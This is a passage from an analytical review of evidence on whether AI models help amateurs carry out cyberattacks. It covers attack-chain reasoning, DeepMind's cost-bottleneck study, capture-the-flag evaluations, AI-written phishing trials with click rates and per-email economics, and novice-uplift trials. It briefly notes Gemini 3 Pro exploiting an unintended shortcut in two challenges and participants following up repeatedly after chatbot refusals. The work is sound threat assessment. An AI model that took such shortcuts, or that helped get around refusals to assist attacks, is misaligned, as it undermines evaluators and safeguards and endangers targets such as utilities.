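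Repeated attempts add less to the chance of success when they are likely to fail for the same reason. The model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested tended to get stuck in loops, trying small variations on an approach that had already failed. If one variation doesn't work on a target, the next probably won't either. But later attempts sometimes benefit from earlier ones. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the target.

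Failures at different stages are also correlated. Suppose half of all targets are badly defended, and each stage of a two-stage attack works on all of those targets and no others. Each stage on its own succeeds half the time, so multiplying the two rates gives 25 per cent. But the whole attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time, because the targets that block the first stage are the same ones that would block the second. Multiplying average success rates can therefore underestimate the danger to the weakest targets and overestimate it for the strongest.

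An attacker can skip three of the five stages in the table if the target's control equipment is open to the internet, as it was in the water attacks of July 2026. Only finding the target and causing the effect remain, so the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 per cent. An amateur who attempts the full chain with a model's help on four stages has a 13 per cent chance, so in this example the operator's carelessness helps the attacker more than AI does.

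Detection works against all of this. Suppose each try at moving through the network has a 10 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance that defenders notice and lock the attacker out for good. Then even an attacker with unlimited tries succeeds only a third of the time (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2)). Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses* says that when stealing data, a model that isn't an expert hacker may exchange more traffic with the infected machine than a human expert would, and so reveal the infection. An agent that does well by trying everything quickly in an exercise where nobody is watching may do badly in a defended network.

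Golden Gate Institute applies similar reasoning to the number of attacks. It predicts a large increase only if AI helps with every step that currently limits the rate, more attacks don't provoke a response such as prosecution, and AI doesn't help defenders equally. These conditions are stricter than the present question requires, because a single severe attack by an amateur would confirm Google DeepMind's concern even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

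### Google DeepMind's bottleneck analysis

To use the chain model, researchers have to know which stages are hard. In its guidance on threat modelling, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises companies to find the stages where AI assistance would be necessary or a significant advantage. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the most detailed public attempt to identify such stages.

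The researchers argued that the main danger was a collapse in the cost of attack stages that had been expensive, slow or dependent on rare skill. They proposed pricing a basket of typical attacks, as statisticians price a basket of typical goods to measure inflation. If AI made the basket much cheaper, more people could afford to attack.

To choose the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 recorded instances of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, from over 20 countries, together with records of major incidents. They looked for attacks that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven types:

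- phishing, in which a deceptive message starts the attack
- malware, including ransomware
- denial of service, which floods a system with traffic
- interception of communications between two parties
- attacks that send a website's database unauthorised instructions
- attacks that plant hostile code in web pages
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about

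The 12,000 instances were attempts to use AI, and many may have achieved nothing. Most also seem to come from known, organised hacking groups, so they are better evidence of what professionals want from a model than of what amateurs do. None of the seven types is specific to industrial equipment, although Stuxnet appears as an example of a zero-day attack.

The researchers then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what 13 famous attacks would cost to repeat. The cases included Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid and the ransomware attack on the Irish health service. For each stage of an attack, the experts estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI, and how much equipment and services would cost. One or two experts estimated each case, then received comments from a colleague or compared answers. The researchers converted the days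 into money using a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10 per cent of the attack's total cost.

| Stage | Cases in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
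| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

Each average probably covers all 13 cases, because the shares add up to about 100 per cent and four of them are below the 10 per cent cutoff. The paper's wording, though, suggests that each average covers only the cases in which that stage was a bottleneck.

Weaponization cost $206,700 on average, or about five months of an expert's time. Weaponization is mostly programming and reconnaissance is mostly reading, so language models are strong in the areas of the two most common bottlenecks. The average cost of actions on objectives, $525,000, is less reliable because it falls to $16,500 without one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020.

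These numbers describe an expert's costs, which may be a poor guide to an amateur's difficulties. Installation took 3 per cent of the cost because a professional does it quickly, but a beginner might fail at it every time. The total cost of an attack is also the sum of the costs of its stages, whereas the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If AI made weaponization free, an expert would still pay about 64 per cent of the original cost, but an amateur who could never have completed that stage would go from no chance of success to some chance. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence about how AI would change an existing attacker's costs than about whether it would enable new attackers.

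Golden Gate Institute praises the work but objects that it leaves out "softer" skills such as money laundering and doesn't consider how attackers and defenders will adapt to each other. The first omission matters much more for ransomware, where criminals have to collect a payment and hide it, than for an attack meant only to turn the power off.

Finally, the researchers tested a model on the skills they had identified. They used 50 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which solving a task reveals a hidden string that proves success. An outside company, Pattern Labs, supplied the challenges and had not published them, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. Some challenges required the model to find and exploit a flaw, and others to avoid detection or reach a goal in a small simulated network. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge, one at a time.

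The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash from December 2024, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy, 4 of the 28 medium and 1 of the 12 hard. Its success rate was 40 per cent on staying hidden, 30 per cent on developing malware, 11 per cent on gathering information and 6 per cent on exploiting flaws. It often made small errors in commands, which ruined tasks with many steps, and it fell back on generic strategies when a challenge required an inventive one.

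The researchers concluded that such models mainly let existing attackers work faster and on a larger scale. In *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) wrote that models of the time were unlikely, in isolation, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities. They also warned that existing tests often overlooked how attackers hide and keep their access. The 2024 model did best at hiding, perhaps because those tasks needed fewer long sequences of exact commands. Concealment may therefore not remain a gap for long, although hiding in a short exercise is much easier than hiding for months inside a real company.

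In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the same 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut in two of those 11, but Google's experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly. The comparison with 2024 isn't exact, because Google now made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if at least one succeeded. An attacker in a real network may not get that many attempts.

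Google had also commissioned 13 harder challenges, each a complete attack with several stages. In preliminary results, Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them. The chain model predicts some drop, but multiplying the success rates of the stages may not be enough to explain a score of zero. If a model had a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages, it would complete the chain about 13 per cent of the time, and ten independent attempts would give it about a 75 per cent chance of at least one success. Gemini 3 Pro probably failed at one particular step almost every time, or kept repeating the same mistake. So in late 2025, a nearly perfect score on single skills still didn't mean that a model could carry out a whole attack.

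### Ready-made tools and services

Amateurs could get help with attacks long before language models existed. Hughes and colleagues describe how sellers of hacking tools found that customers couldn't operate them, began charging for help, and then found it more profitable to sell the whole thing as a service. Separate groups now specialise in breaking into systems or renting out networks of hijacked machines, and staff with almost no technical skill can do some of the work. AI may therefore add little to the help amateurs can already get.

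A study drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years, found that people with little skill got less use out of AI coding tools than out of ready-made scripts. Those who benefited were mostly already skilled and used AI for ordinary programming, in place of cheat sheets. Beginners also wanted the company and approval of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for that.

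Sperisen and colleagues give the main reason to doubt that this will last. Unskilled attackers used to depend on code from better programmers, even to exploit publicly known flaws, and they couldn't change it when it didn't fit the target. Claude Code can write such code on demand, run it and adapt it to the target. Some people may still find an agent daunting to install, but a chatbot can help them with that.

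The two findings are compatible because Hughes and colleagues describe what criminals had done, while RAND tested what an agent could do against systems that nobody was defending. They also cover different periods, since Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026 and RAND tested the models available that April. Forums may also miss some of the change, because beginners who get good answers from a chatbot have less reason to post questions. In Anthropic's records, Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled users turn to Claude for live operations in the second half of their study, which hints at such a change.

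The ability to adapt matters most for attacks that nobody sells. Criminals sell services for crimes that make money and work on many victims, such as ransomware. For those crimes, an amateur with an agent may do no better than one who pays a gang, provided the gang accepts the customer. Few people want to buy a tool that disrupts one particular town's water treatment. An agent could in principle write one, but the amateur would have to get it the plant's documents and a way into the plant's network.

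## Experiments with AI-written phishing messages

Researchers have tested AI-written text on real people mainly through phishing experiments. In a typical experiment, each recipient gets a message written by a person, a model or both together. Every message contains a link unique to its recipient, and a server records who clicks it. Anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the study. The main result is the click rate, the percentage of recipients who clicked.

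Some researchers recruit volunteers, who agree to take part in a study about emails without knowing that it concerns phishing. Others work with an employer that already sends its staff test phishing messages. An employer can supply thousands of recipients, though they may not have consented individually.

### The 2024 trial

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues ran the main early trial, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Spear phishing is phishing with messages tailored to the recipient. The researchers recruited 101 people at and around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25.

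The first group got an ordinary spam message, and 12 per cent clicked. The second group got an email written by human experts, and 54 per cent clicked. The third group got emails that an AI tool had researched, written and sent without human help, and again 54 per cent clicked. The fourth group got emails from the same tool, but a person could correct its work first, and 56 per cent clicked.

In groups this small, one person changes the click rate by about four percentage points. The trial is good evidence that a well-made email beats spam, but it can't show whether the AI was somewhat better or worse than the experts. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the tool tailored each message, so the comparison wasn't quite equal. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same sample and click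 rates, so this later article doesn't count as a second result.

The tool found accurate and useful information about 88 per cent of its targets. Participants had made this easier by stating their university and field of work when they signed up. Specialists had spent about 260 hours building the tool and refined its instructions through extensive testing. The 54 per cent result therefore comes from an expert-built system, which may do much better than a beginner with a chatbot.

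*AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes an earlier trial with 112 participants, in which emails written by GPT-4 had a click rate of 37 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for emails that people wrote using an expert method and 62 per cent for emails that combined the two. Better models may explain the improvement since then, but the later trial also tailored each email to its recipient.

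### Larger and later studies

Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, tested 9,129 employees of a large public university. They gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions and found the resulting emails about equally effective. GPT-4 did better when the message concerned an upcoming event. The emails imitated messages from colleagues' accounts or the university's addresses, so the results apply more to an attacker spreading through an organisation than to an outsider first getting in.

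In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, a collaboration with Reuters, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 senior volunteers in California, and 12 of the volunteers (11 per cent) clicked a link. Reporters had produced several dozen emails with ordinary chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive.

Carrier Management (2025), which republished the Reuters report, also gives a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8 per cent of test emails the year before. The AI emails got 12 clicks from 268 emails, a rate of 4.5 per cent. The share of volunteers who clicked was about twice Proofpoint's figure, but each volunteer received up to three emails. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so it can't measure uplift. It does show that journalists can use ordinary chatbots to produce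 emails that some people click, which is closer to what an amateur would do than using a purpose-built tool.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of tailored messages. The researchers emailed 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its compulsory phishing training. An automated program looked up each person's email address in a search engine and downloaded the top results. Small models running on the researchers' own hardware then summarised those pages and wrote a tailored message. For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 tailored emails, spending seven minutes on each. Other staff received a generic email written by GPT-4o or a person.

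| Trial | Recipients | AI alone | Skilled person | Spam or generic email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 trial described by Schneier on Security | 112 | 37% | 74% | – |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101 | 54% | 54% | 12% |
| Heiding and Lermen, 2025 | 108 | 11% | – | – |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | 10.0% | 24.2% | 3.7% (AI), 4.1% (human) |

AI tailoring probably raised the click rate by less than the German study's headline result, a near tripling, because the groups being compared were different. Everyone who got a tailored email had some public information online, but most people who got a generic email had none. Among the few hundred people with public information who got a generic email, about 5 per cent clicked on the human-written one and about 7 per cent on the AI-written one. The click rate for tailored emails was between one and a half and two times as high as these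 rates.

More information about a person didn't make the emails work better. People with the most public information about them clicked least, and the study found that the models turned long profiles into vaguer messages. A stronger model might not have this problem. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models.

Click rates from different trials are hard to compare because recipients' expectations, message topics and workplaces differ. The German staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, while the participants in 2024 expected marketing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment with 7,225 students in which one topic drew clicks from 37.3 per cent, against an average of 13.3 per cent. Czybik and colleagues mention a study by Weinz and colleagues, with 36,699 recipients, in which click rates exceeded 30 per cent, particularly in smaller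 companies.

### Success, cost and language

AI could help a phisher by making each message more effective or cheaper, or by letting the sender write fluently in a language they don't speak.

AI has done little to raise experts' success rate per message. The model matched skilled writers in two of the trials and did much worse in the German one. A poor writer could gain more, since emails as good as an expert's would be a large improvement on spam. But no trial asked amateurs to write phishing emails with and without AI, so nobody has measured this gain. Amateurs may also do better without AI than this comparison suggests, because they can copy a message that has worked before. The human-written generic email in the German trial was adapted from an old training template, and it did as well as GPT-4o's.

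The evidence on cost is much stronger. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research a target and write an email by hand, while their tool did both for about four cents. In Germany the cost was about three cents per email, or 30 cents per click at a click rate of 10 per cent, whereas the human expert needed about 29 minutes of work per click.

Heiding and colleagues also estimated what this does to a criminal's income. The expected revenue from one email is

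r = m × p × q,

where m is the money from a successful fraud, p the chance of a click and q the chance that a click leads to payment. They set m at $136 and, in their middle case, q at 2.35 per cent. An expert's email and an AI email then both bring in about $1.70. But the expert needs half an hour for each, and the tool needs a minute of human time, so an hour's work brings in about $3.50 for the expert and about $100 for the tool. The value of q is the weak point, since the researchers borrowed it from legitimate marketing for lack of anything better. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

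These savings favour organised criminals over amateurs. In the middle case, an attacker would have to target about 10,000 people before the savings covered the cost of developing the tool. Someone trying to get into one water company would perhaps write to a few dozen people and save some hours at most. An amateur could still benefit if someone else built the tool and sold it cheaply.

Fluency in the target's language is the benefit that most clearly helps amateurs more than experts. A criminal group or an intelligence service can find someone who speaks the language, while a person working alone often can't. A model can also continue the conversation if the target replies, which a translated template can't do. But the experiments provide almost no evidence on this, because Heiding and Lermen tested only English and none of the trials compared senders who knew the language with senders who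 didn't. The best support is testimony, such as that of former forced workers in Asian scam compounds, who told Reuters they had used ChatGPT to translate. An amateur who attacks targets in their own country gains nothing from the added fluency.

### What a click leaves out

The 12 people Heiding and Lermen call "compromised" had only clicked a link and opened a web page. An attacker usually needs them to do more, such as enter a password or open a file. Heiding and colleagues left what happens after the click to future work.

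Some studies have also measured what recipients did after clicking. Bethany and colleagues recorded separately who clicked and who went on to enter data. *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a thesis about a simulated campaign at a professional services firm, found that AI-tailored emails led to more clicks and more completed actions than earlier generic emails. Emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the action than emails tailored to the individual, perhaps because very personal details made recipients suspicious.

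Bethany and colleagues also cite research on real phishing sites, in which at least 7.42 per cent of visitors gave up their login details and later suffered fraud. If that rate applied to the 330 people who clicked on AI-tailored emails in Germany, the attacker would have obtained about 24 passwords. The two figures come from different populations, so this estimate is only an illustration.

In the same illustration, a click rate of 4.1 per cent gives each email about a 0.3 per cent chance of yielding a password. An attacker who writes to 1,000 employees then has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one password, if the employees act independently. Tailoring by AI can add very little to that. At a small utility with 20 employees, raising the click rate from 4.1 to 10 per cent would increase the attacker's chance from about 6 per cent to 14 per cent. AI-written phishing may therefore help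 most against small organisations, but even there the attacker would usually fail.

These trials support the claim that AI can help at the delivery stage, which was already one of the easier stages of an attack. None of them tested whether an attacker could use a stolen password before the employee reported the mistake, keep that access, or move through the network, and none involved industrial equipment.

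### Filters, training and stronger logins

Automatic filters stop most phishing attempts before they reach anyone. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, about 5 per cent of attempts got past the filters over 60 days. Both large university studies let their emails bypass the filters, so their click rates do not account for the messages that a filter would have stopped.

But filters may be weaker against tailored messages. Czybik and colleagues report that the German university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of their 3,949 emails. Filters look for known text and senders, and a model can write a different message for every recipient. The attacker's infrastructure is harder to vary, and the researchers note that their repeated sender names could have exposed the campaign.

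AI can also help defenders. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, it recognised about 97 per cent and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to show that the method would work in practice. The university in the study by Bethany and colleagues delivered about 30 million emails in 90 days, so a false alarm on one in a thousand would hold up about 30,000.

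The evidence on training is mixed. Two earlier exercises at the German university had click rates of 5.3 and 7.0 per cent, compared with 4.1 per cent for the similar human-written email in the new study. Staff may have learned to recognise such messages, but more of them may also have been on holiday. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work, recommends adding personalised attacks to the training and advises organisations to assume that some accounts will still be compromised.

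That makes the login more important. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a stolen password alone doesn't open the account. Criminals entered Colonial Pipeline through an old account that lacked this protection. Czybik and colleagues recommend multi-factor authentication for all critical services, although they didn't test it. It would not have stopped the attack on the Irish health service, which began with an infected attachment. Against that kind of attack, the researchers recommend limiting what each account can reach and dividing the network into separate parts. At a utility, strictly separating the office network from the operational technology would keep an intruder who had fooled an office worker from reaching the machinery.

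## Trials that gave novices an AI assistant

Phishing trials measure how recipients react to a message. To test whether AI makes someone a better attacker, researchers have people attack practice systems, usually capture-the-flag challenges, and compare how far they get with and without a model. Most of these studies used chatbots from 2024 and 2025, which gave advice that participants had to carry out themselves.

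### RAND's trial of 2025 chatbots

The trial most relevant to amateurs is one RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI wanted to know how much AI helps attackers less skilled than expert researchers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in three areas: operating in a network, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Aguirre and colleagues compared two groups of about 78 people and reported results separately for novices and for "technical participants", some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

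Participants with AI used leading 2025 models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that took participants through an attack from beginning to end. Participants had eight hours to work on them.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced them.

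Even a gain of 18 percentage points can fail a significance test when the groups are small. Suppose 8 of 40 novices complete a chain without AI and 15 of 40 complete it with AI. The gain is 17.5 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true gains that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about −2 to 37 points. That range includes both no effect and a near tripling of the completion rate.

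So the trial found no firm evidence that chatbots helped novices, but that doesn't show they were useless. The 18-point figure could also be too high. Three chains and two groups of participants give at least six comparisons, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually inflated somewhat by chance. The contrast between 18 and 5 points is even less certain, because it combines the uncertainty of two estimates. Aguirre and colleagues call it limited evidence that AI narrows the gap between skill levels, as other studies have found.

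Nearly everyone in both groups failed the harder chains, so completion rates can't show whether the AI helped people get further without finishing. If a model took people from the second question to the second-last one, the completion rate would still be close to zero.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues took as a sign of onboarding uplift. Help with getting started could increase the number of people who attempt an attack without getting them past its bottleneck. It could also keep people trying for longer, and the researchers advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers. They also recommend that future studies focus on bottleneck tasks.

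AI may also have saved time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures cover only people who finished, so the groups compared may differ in skill despite random assignment. The novices who finished without AI were probably the strongest, while AI may have enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly. If so, the comparison would understate the time AI saves.

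Half of the people with AI (about 39) were refused at least once, and 40 per cent of those (about 16) had to follow up three or more times. The refusals made them less efficient. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, which is the right test for somebody who uses a commercial chatbot, but it may understate what the same models could do for an attacker who had a version without safeguards.

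### The same challenges with a coding agent

RAND gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, running on two of Anthropic's newer models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With simple instructions, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including some that almost no participant had completed in eight hours with a chatbot. A person intervened only to work around processes that had stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues report that using the models cost less than $20 for the whole set.

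In the re-test, RAND's researchers operated the agent themselves, with no novices and no control group. It therefore measured what the agent could do rather than what people could do with a model's help, which the trial had measured. The researchers had already run the trial, so they knew that every challenge had a solution. They could also recognise a process that had stopped, which a beginner might mistake for slow progress. A repeat of the trial would count the novices who couldn't install the agent, gave up when it refused, or stopped too early because it wrongly reported success.

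Even so, the re-test makes the trial a poor guide to what novices can do now. People with chatbots failed at the harder chains, and much of their difficulty probably came in carrying out the advice, which an agent does itself. For the trial's result to hold today, novices would have to fail at installing a program and stating a goal in plain language, which is much less likely. The re-test used models available in April 2026, so the trial was already out of date when RAND published it at the end of May. Those models were publicly available, and Anthropic had a stronger one, Mythos Preview, with restricted access.

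The re-test used newer models than the trial and ran them as an agent instead of a chatbot, so it can't show which change mattered more. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from a 24-hour US university competition with 95 participants. The researchers wrote 17 new challenges for the event and studied how 41 of the participants used a chat assistant. At the same time, they ran four agent programs, each with three Claude models, on the same challenges.

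The best of these 12 combinations cost about $96 and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have put it in second place. The agents needed about a fifth of the human teams' total time. All the agent programs did about equally badly with weaker models, but with stronger models the program's design made a large difference, and programs that could plan ahead and use tools interactively did best. Both changes therefore probably contributed to RAND's result.

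RAND's challenges were too hard to show how much chatbots helped people, and then too easy to show how capable the agent was. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that such tests may soon be of little use, and that AISI's larger simulated networks may have the same problem if nobody defends them. They want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. They also point out that AI may be helping defenders, which a test of attack skills alone doesn't measure.

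### Results on easier or narrower tasks

RAND's finding agreed with an older one from Meta, now mainly of historical interest. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested 31 experts in offensive security and 31 people who counted as novices but had technical backgrounds. All were Meta employees and had to be familiar with the Linux command line. Each person spent an hour attacking a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with a search engine and Llama 3 405B, a large Meta model of the time. An attack had four phases, from finding out what the machine was running to taking full control of it.

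The novices completed 32 of 124 possible phases (about 26 per cent) without the model and 39 of 124 (about 31 per cent) with it, a relative increase of 22 per cent. The p-value was 0.34, so a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time if the model had no effect. The experts completed 6 per cent fewer phases with the model, a difference even more consistent with chance. No novice completed all four phases in either hour.

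Everyone in Meta's study worked without the model in the first hour and with it in the second, so what novices learned in the first hour may have helped them in the second. But some sessions ran late, so people may have been rushed at the end. RAND avoided both problems by comparing separate groups. Meta's study suggests that refusals can't fully explain why chatbots helped so little, because its participants used a version of the model without safeguards. However, that model was much weaker than the ones in RAND's trial.

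The Meta volunteers' impressions were a poor guide to their results. Of the 31 novices, 22 felt they learned faster with the model, and as a group they reported significantly less mental effort. Yet the volunteers' ratings of the help had almost no correlation with the time they saved. An attacker's claim that AI helped is therefore weak evidence of how much it helped.

Two later studies found significant gains for novices, on tasks that were easier or covered less of an attack. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues chose eight simple tasks that a low-skilled opportunist might realistically try and divided each into steps. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, either with code written by AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 of a step further on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven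 of the eight tasks.

A second analysis by the same researchers was less conclusive. It estimated a 59 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it. The interval ran from 46 to 72 per cent, which includes 50 per cent, or no difference. With only eight tasks, the analysis had little power to detect a modest effect.

Che and colleagues chose tasks that were feasible for novices and counted partial progress, which may explain why they found a significant effect where RAND mostly didn't. These choices make a study more likely to detect an effect, but a person who gets one step further has not necessarily completed an attack.

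The other study was about reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without its source code. Attackers use it to find flaws, and defenders use it to study malware. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) asked 24 novices and 24 experts to examine two programs each, with AI help on one of the two, chosen at random. Participants then explained in writing how to obtain each program's hidden string, and two researchers marked the explanations out of 8.

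The researchers divided each mark by the minutes spent to get an "understanding rate". With AI, the novices' rate rose from about 0.04 to 0.07 points a minute and no longer differed significantly from the experts' rate, which hardly changed. This is the strongest experimental evidence that AI can bring less-skilled people closer to experts, especially since the models were older ones such as GPT-4o.

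But the novices in that study averaged about two years of reverse engineering experience, so they were not amateurs in the sense of the 2024 capability level. The measure also favors speed. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns 6 points in 80, though the second person understands far more. Participants only had to explain an attack, so the study did not test whether they could have carried it out.

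*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) helps to explain why beginners might gain most at the start. The study followed one student, who was also its co-author, for almost a year. She had about six years' experience of running computer systems but had never tried hacking. Using an agent program with mostly older Claude models, she solved four of five challenges from an Austrian national competition. The study compared her results with those reported by 29 people who had tried the same challenges.

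One beginner's challenge took her seven hours, partly because the agent couldn't operate a necessary tool; the other participants averaged less than two. But a hard one took her four hours, while the few others who reported a time averaged nearly eight. She made more attempts than average at every challenge, and still hadn't solved one after 20 attempts and ten hours.

Before the study, she did not know how or where to start. She found the agent most useful for giving her an overview of possible approaches and a sensible order for trying them, which fits RAND's finding about the early questions. By the end she could do beginner-level tasks without help, so the gain may last after someone stops using the AI. But results from one technically experienced person can't establish an average effect, particularly when she helped write the study and the agent's developers supported it.

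### Weaker and stronger teams in competitions

Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, has published a much larger comparison. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on the company's three-day competition with 36 challenges, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5 per cent slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The company blamed this on poor oversight and too little skill with the tools. Elite teams worked several times faster with AI.

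Weaker teams gained less speed from AI, but they seem to have gained more in the number of challenges solved. Among all active teams, those with AI had 3.2 times the solve rate of those without, compared with 1.7 times among the top 5 per cent. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025* says that AI can help lower-ranked teams solve meaningfully more challenges. This could even explain their smaller gain in speed, because teams probably spend longer on challenges beyond their usual ability. The solve rate matters more than speed here, because an amateur attacker can be slow and still succeed.

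Neither result shows that AI caused the difference, because teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may already have been more skilled or better funded. Tang and colleagues describe the competition as organised around AI agents, which would have attracted teams that had built good ones. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that AI helps only trained staff, and it uses the results to urge employers to keep training people. Its counts of solved challenges are more trustworthy than its explanation of why the weaker teams were slow.

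AI's advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges, at 3.89 times, and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones. Three of the challenges went unsolved by any team with AI. A model that can't solve a challenge may therefore leave its user stuck, unless the user is skilled enough to work out what to do next.

Tang and colleagues could see more closely what goes wrong because they had the 2,299 messages that participants exchanged with the chat assistant. Beginners often left out details that the model needed. Some repeatedly asked for the solution, hoping for a better answer, which the researchers call "answer shopping". Experts gave the model more technical information and got better results. As the competition went on, many teams stopped working through problems with the assistant and handed it whole tasks instead.

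Participants blamed the model for flawed reasoning, invented facts and code that didn't work. But the agents, which wrote their own instructions, did not run into the same problems, so the participants were probably partly at fault. The researchers concluded that poor instructions often held teams back more than the model's reasoning did. The study had no comparison group without AI, so it doesn't show whether AI helped or hindered the beginners.

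Experience with AI partly made up for a lack of hacking knowledge. People with little hacking knowledge but plenty of AI experience achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate hacking knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. However, the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, and someone who has solved more than five is hardly a complete beginner. The 41 participants were also divided among many categories, so a few individuals could have produced the pattern. Still, some participants with little or no background used the assistant to learn unfamiliar concepts and then solved challenges that they couldn't otherwise have attempted.

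### Does AI level skills or reward judgement?

Some evidence in the studies suggests that AI narrows skill gaps by helping beginners most, which would support Google DeepMind's concern. Other evidence suggests that it mainly helps people who can check its work. In that case, it would help existing attackers more, and amateurs would remain stuck.

| Study | Less-skilled people in it | Comparison | Result for them |
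|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 31 technical staff at Meta | The same people without the model | 39 phases completed, up from 32; not significant |
| Aguirre and colleagues | The novices among 157 participants | A randomly assigned group without AI | 18 points more on the easiest chain; completion estimates mostly not significant |
| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Internet only | 0.88 of a step further; significant in the main analysis |
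| Basque and colleagues | 24 people with about two years' experience | A similar program without AI | Understanding rate nearly doubled; significant |
| Mitchell, on Hack The Box | Lower-ranked teams | Teams that chose not to use AI | More challenges solved, but 12.5 per cent slower |

The evidence that AI narrows the gap between less-skilled and skilled people is somewhat stronger. In all three studies that measured both groups with and without AI (Meta's, RAND's and the one on reverse engineering), the less-skilled people gained more, although the difference in Meta's and RAND's studies could be due to chance. Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers closed 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. That figure may be too high if the researchers identified the weaker performers by their scores without AI, because some people who score badly once would do better the next time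 even without AI.

The gap between novices and experts narrows partly because experts have less room to improve. An expert who completes 80% of tasks unaided can gain at most 20 percentage points, while a novice who completes 20% can gain up to 80.

Being able to check a model's answers matters most when they are wrong. Basque and colleagues found that details the model invented misled even some experts, particularly when they asked it to identify flaws. Participants who labelled more parts of a program by hand understood it better, but the number of labels the model supplied was not related to understanding. Beginners are less able to spot a wrong answer and have fewer alternatives to try.

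These findings are compatible. A model can bring a beginner up to roughly the level at which the model itself works reliably, but only someone who can correct the model can go further. That level rises as models improve, so some of the experts' advantage in these studies reflects the weaknesses of models from 2024 and 2025. RAND's agent needed hardly any correction on the same challenges that people using chatbots had failed to solve.

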